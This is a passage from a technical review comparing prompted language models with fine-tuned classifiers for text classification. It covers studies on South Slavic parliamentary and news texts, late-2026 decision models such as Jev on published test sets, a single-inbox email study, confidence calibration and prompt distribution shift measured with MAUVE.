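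The study is weaker evidence against prompting in general, because its own prompted models were small and GPT-4o closed almost 60% of the gap between them and the best encoder on all three hate-speech sets. Those scores come from an earlier paper, though, and may not cover the same test items. Zhang and colleagues added more tasks in the published version to show that the pattern generalises, but they still advise choosing the method by the task.

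In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) tested larger prompted models on 14 test sets, 11 in Bosnian, Croatian, Macedonian, Serbian or Slovenian and three in English. The tasks were to identify the sentiment and topic of parliamentary speeches, the topic of news articles and the genre of web pages. They gave each model label definitions in English but no examples, and compared it with an existing classifier for each task.

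Across all test sets, the average rank among ten systems was 2.29 for GPT-5, 2.36 for GPT-4o, 3.21 for the fine-tuned classifiers and 3.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most prompted models matched or beat the sentiment classifier, although it had been trained on 13,000 hand-labelled sentences. On topic and genre, the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of the prompted models, probably because those categories follow detailed guidelines. The genre result is less reliable than the topic result because each South Slavic genre set has only 80 texts and excludes difficult cases.

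Two of the four classifiers were trained on labels from a language model. GPT-4o labelled about 30,000 speeches for the parliamentary topic classifier, and a language model labelled 15,000 articles for the news classifier. An organisation can label its own text this way, and then needs human labels mainly to check the result.

The parliamentary topic classifier's advantage is speed. It took 0.02 seconds per speech, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most prompted models and 5.5 seconds for GPT-5. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues call the prompted models three to seven times slower, but by these figures most of them are 30 to 70 times slower. Processing a million speeches one after another would take under six hours with the classifier and about 64 days with GPT-5. Prompted models also sometimes returned labels that were not among the options. A distilled DeepSeek model did this most often,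 for 8% of news articles, while most others did it for fewer than 1%.

The prompted models did only slightly worse in less common languages. Their macro F1 on South Slavic speeches was 2 to 7 points lower than on English ones for sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower for topics.

### Late-2026 models on published tests

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 papers from leading computational-linguistics conferences and replaced each paper's model with Jev. They kept the papers' test data and metrics, which gave 46 test sets, and wrote Jev's questions from the papers' label definitions. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 sets. It did so on all 8 sets where the published method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had.

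Results in specialised fields vary just as much. The scores below are on different metrics, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Test set | Options | Jev | Published method | Paper's prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: role of each sentence in a judgment | 7 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 8.0 |
| Medicine: factual accuracy of trial summaries | 5 levels | 53.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Medicine: role of each sentence in an abstract | 6 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 47.6 |
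| Medicine: reports of device failures | 1,154 | 32.9 | 54.0 | 43.0 |
| Science: subject of arXiv papers | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| Security: matching text to attack techniques | 737 | 44.0 | 77.0 | none |
| Assistants: CLINC150 with out-of-scope requests | 76 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 83.7 |

Jev's tie on medical abstracts used a decision threshold fitted on labelled development data, as the original paper did. The score in the CLINC150 row depends heavily on the test format, since the same model scored 97.8 when Iqbal and colleagues offered it only the correct group of intents. In their financial sentiment test, Jev scored almost 12 points below a fully trained DeBERTa. *GATech at AbjadMed* also reports that specialised encoders beat larger language models at sorting Arabic medical texts into 82 categories. The larger models included Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, which re-ranked candidate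 categories without training.

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to annotation rules that the label name doesn't convey. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference data. But adding such rules to the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so unstated rules may account for less of the shortfall than the count of 18 suggests.

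A follow-up test used 500 training labels and a validation set, 876 to 1,500 labels in all, on 13 tasks where Jev had scored below the published result. Jev's weights stayed fixed while a search program wrote alternative questions and a logistic regression combined Jev's answers. This closed a median 72% of the gap to the published score, for about $1.66 per task. Fine-tuning an encoder such as RoBERTa on the same labels closed 59%, and training an adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, closed 97% in about an hour on one data-centre chip.

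The researchers developed the search on eight of the 13 tasks while looking at test scores, which biases the results in its favour. But the other five tasks, which they added by a fixed rule, gave the same 72%.

The strongest option in both late-2026 studies was a general-purpose model trained on labeled data from the domain. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same with older models, as a fully fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat RoBERTa-large.

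Decision models from other companies performed about as well as Jev. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions fell in the same group as Jev (level with the published method, behind it but competitive with prompted models, or behind both) on 41 of 45 test sets. Neither study ran a flagship generative model, so their scores may understate what prompting could achieve in late 2026. Both studies also leave out slot filling and entity recognition.

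### From the test set to daily use

*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026), a study of one person's email, is the closest of these to a field test. The owner of the inbox labelled 722 messages in Italian and English by type and urgency, and answered three yes-or-no questions whose answers trigger an assistant's actions, such as whether a message needs a reply. Lucca kept 135 messages for testing. He compared a logistic regression on word and character counts with two small open decision models, Tev1 with 0.8 and 4 billion weights, which he fine-tuned on the same labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two training runs except in the first row.

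| Labels | Type: logistic regression | Type: Tev1 0.8B | Type: Tev1 4B | Yes/no questions: logistic regression | Yes/no questions: Tev1 0.8B | Yes/no questions: Tev1 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 52.6 | 53.3 | – | 75.6 | 65.7 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 |

Without labels, both decision models did worse than always giving the most common answer, which would score 58.5 on type and 82.7 on the yes-or-no questions. In Lucca's earlier work on this inbox, the best hosted model did better, and a logistic regression trained on about 200 labels had no significant lead over it. On message type, the trained systems differed by at most six emails, well within chance. On the yes-or-no questions, the logistic regression was ahead at every budget and took 0.7 milliseconds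 per question, against 306 and 1,681 for the fine-tuned models. It did poorly on rare types and never predicted "offer" or "spam", which had 7 and 8 training examples. The larger Tev1 had a clearly better macro F1 on type, 58.1 to 40.6.

The inbox's owner wrote the labels while reviewing a model's suggestions, which may have influenced the labels. Results from a single inbox also can't show how often the simple method performs better.

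Deployed systems often act only on predictions made with high confidence, and benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether that confidence is justified. On hate speech, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to its answers on 45.5% of the posts, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. Class frequencies can also change, as when complaints to a bank jump after an outage. Iqbal and colleagues simulated such changes by resampling their test sets. On average, a confidence threshold chosen beforehand worked almost as well after the changes, but one change raised Jev's error rate by 22 percentage points among the hate-speech answers that passed the threshold.

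People also phrase requests in ways that a benchmark does not. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models on the paraphrases. As with Bommarito's synthetic tests, the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable but their scores did not, and here the scores fell significantly.

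The largest of these studies of deployment is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, by Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum, from April 2026. They used 479,000 English conversations with OpenAI's models from between April 2023 and May 2024, and grouped the opening prompts by period, type of user and region. They then fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on the prompts and responses of one group and tested them on another. They compared each model with the same model fine-tuned on data from the test group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

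The shift between the two sets of prompts was measured with MAUVE, which needs no labels. MAUVE turns each prompt into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. The score is near 1 when the distributions are nearly the same and near 0 when they are very different. Two random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96.

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
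|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. Models trained on older prompts were only slightly worse than up-to-date ones, and the gap grew with the delay. The other two losses are so lopsided that something besides the prompts may be involved. Seegmiller and Preum report MAUVE for random samples but no win rate between two models trained on random samples, which would have shown how far the judging method itself favours one side.

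MAUVE doesn't explain the pattern either. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet losses were twice as high across user types. This may be partly due to the test design. In the period tests, the comparison model also trained on all earlier months, so the two models had similar training data, whereas the user groups and regions did not overlap. A company could still track MAUVE on its own logs as a cheap warning that requests are changing, but it would have to label a fresh sample to know whether accuracy has dropped.
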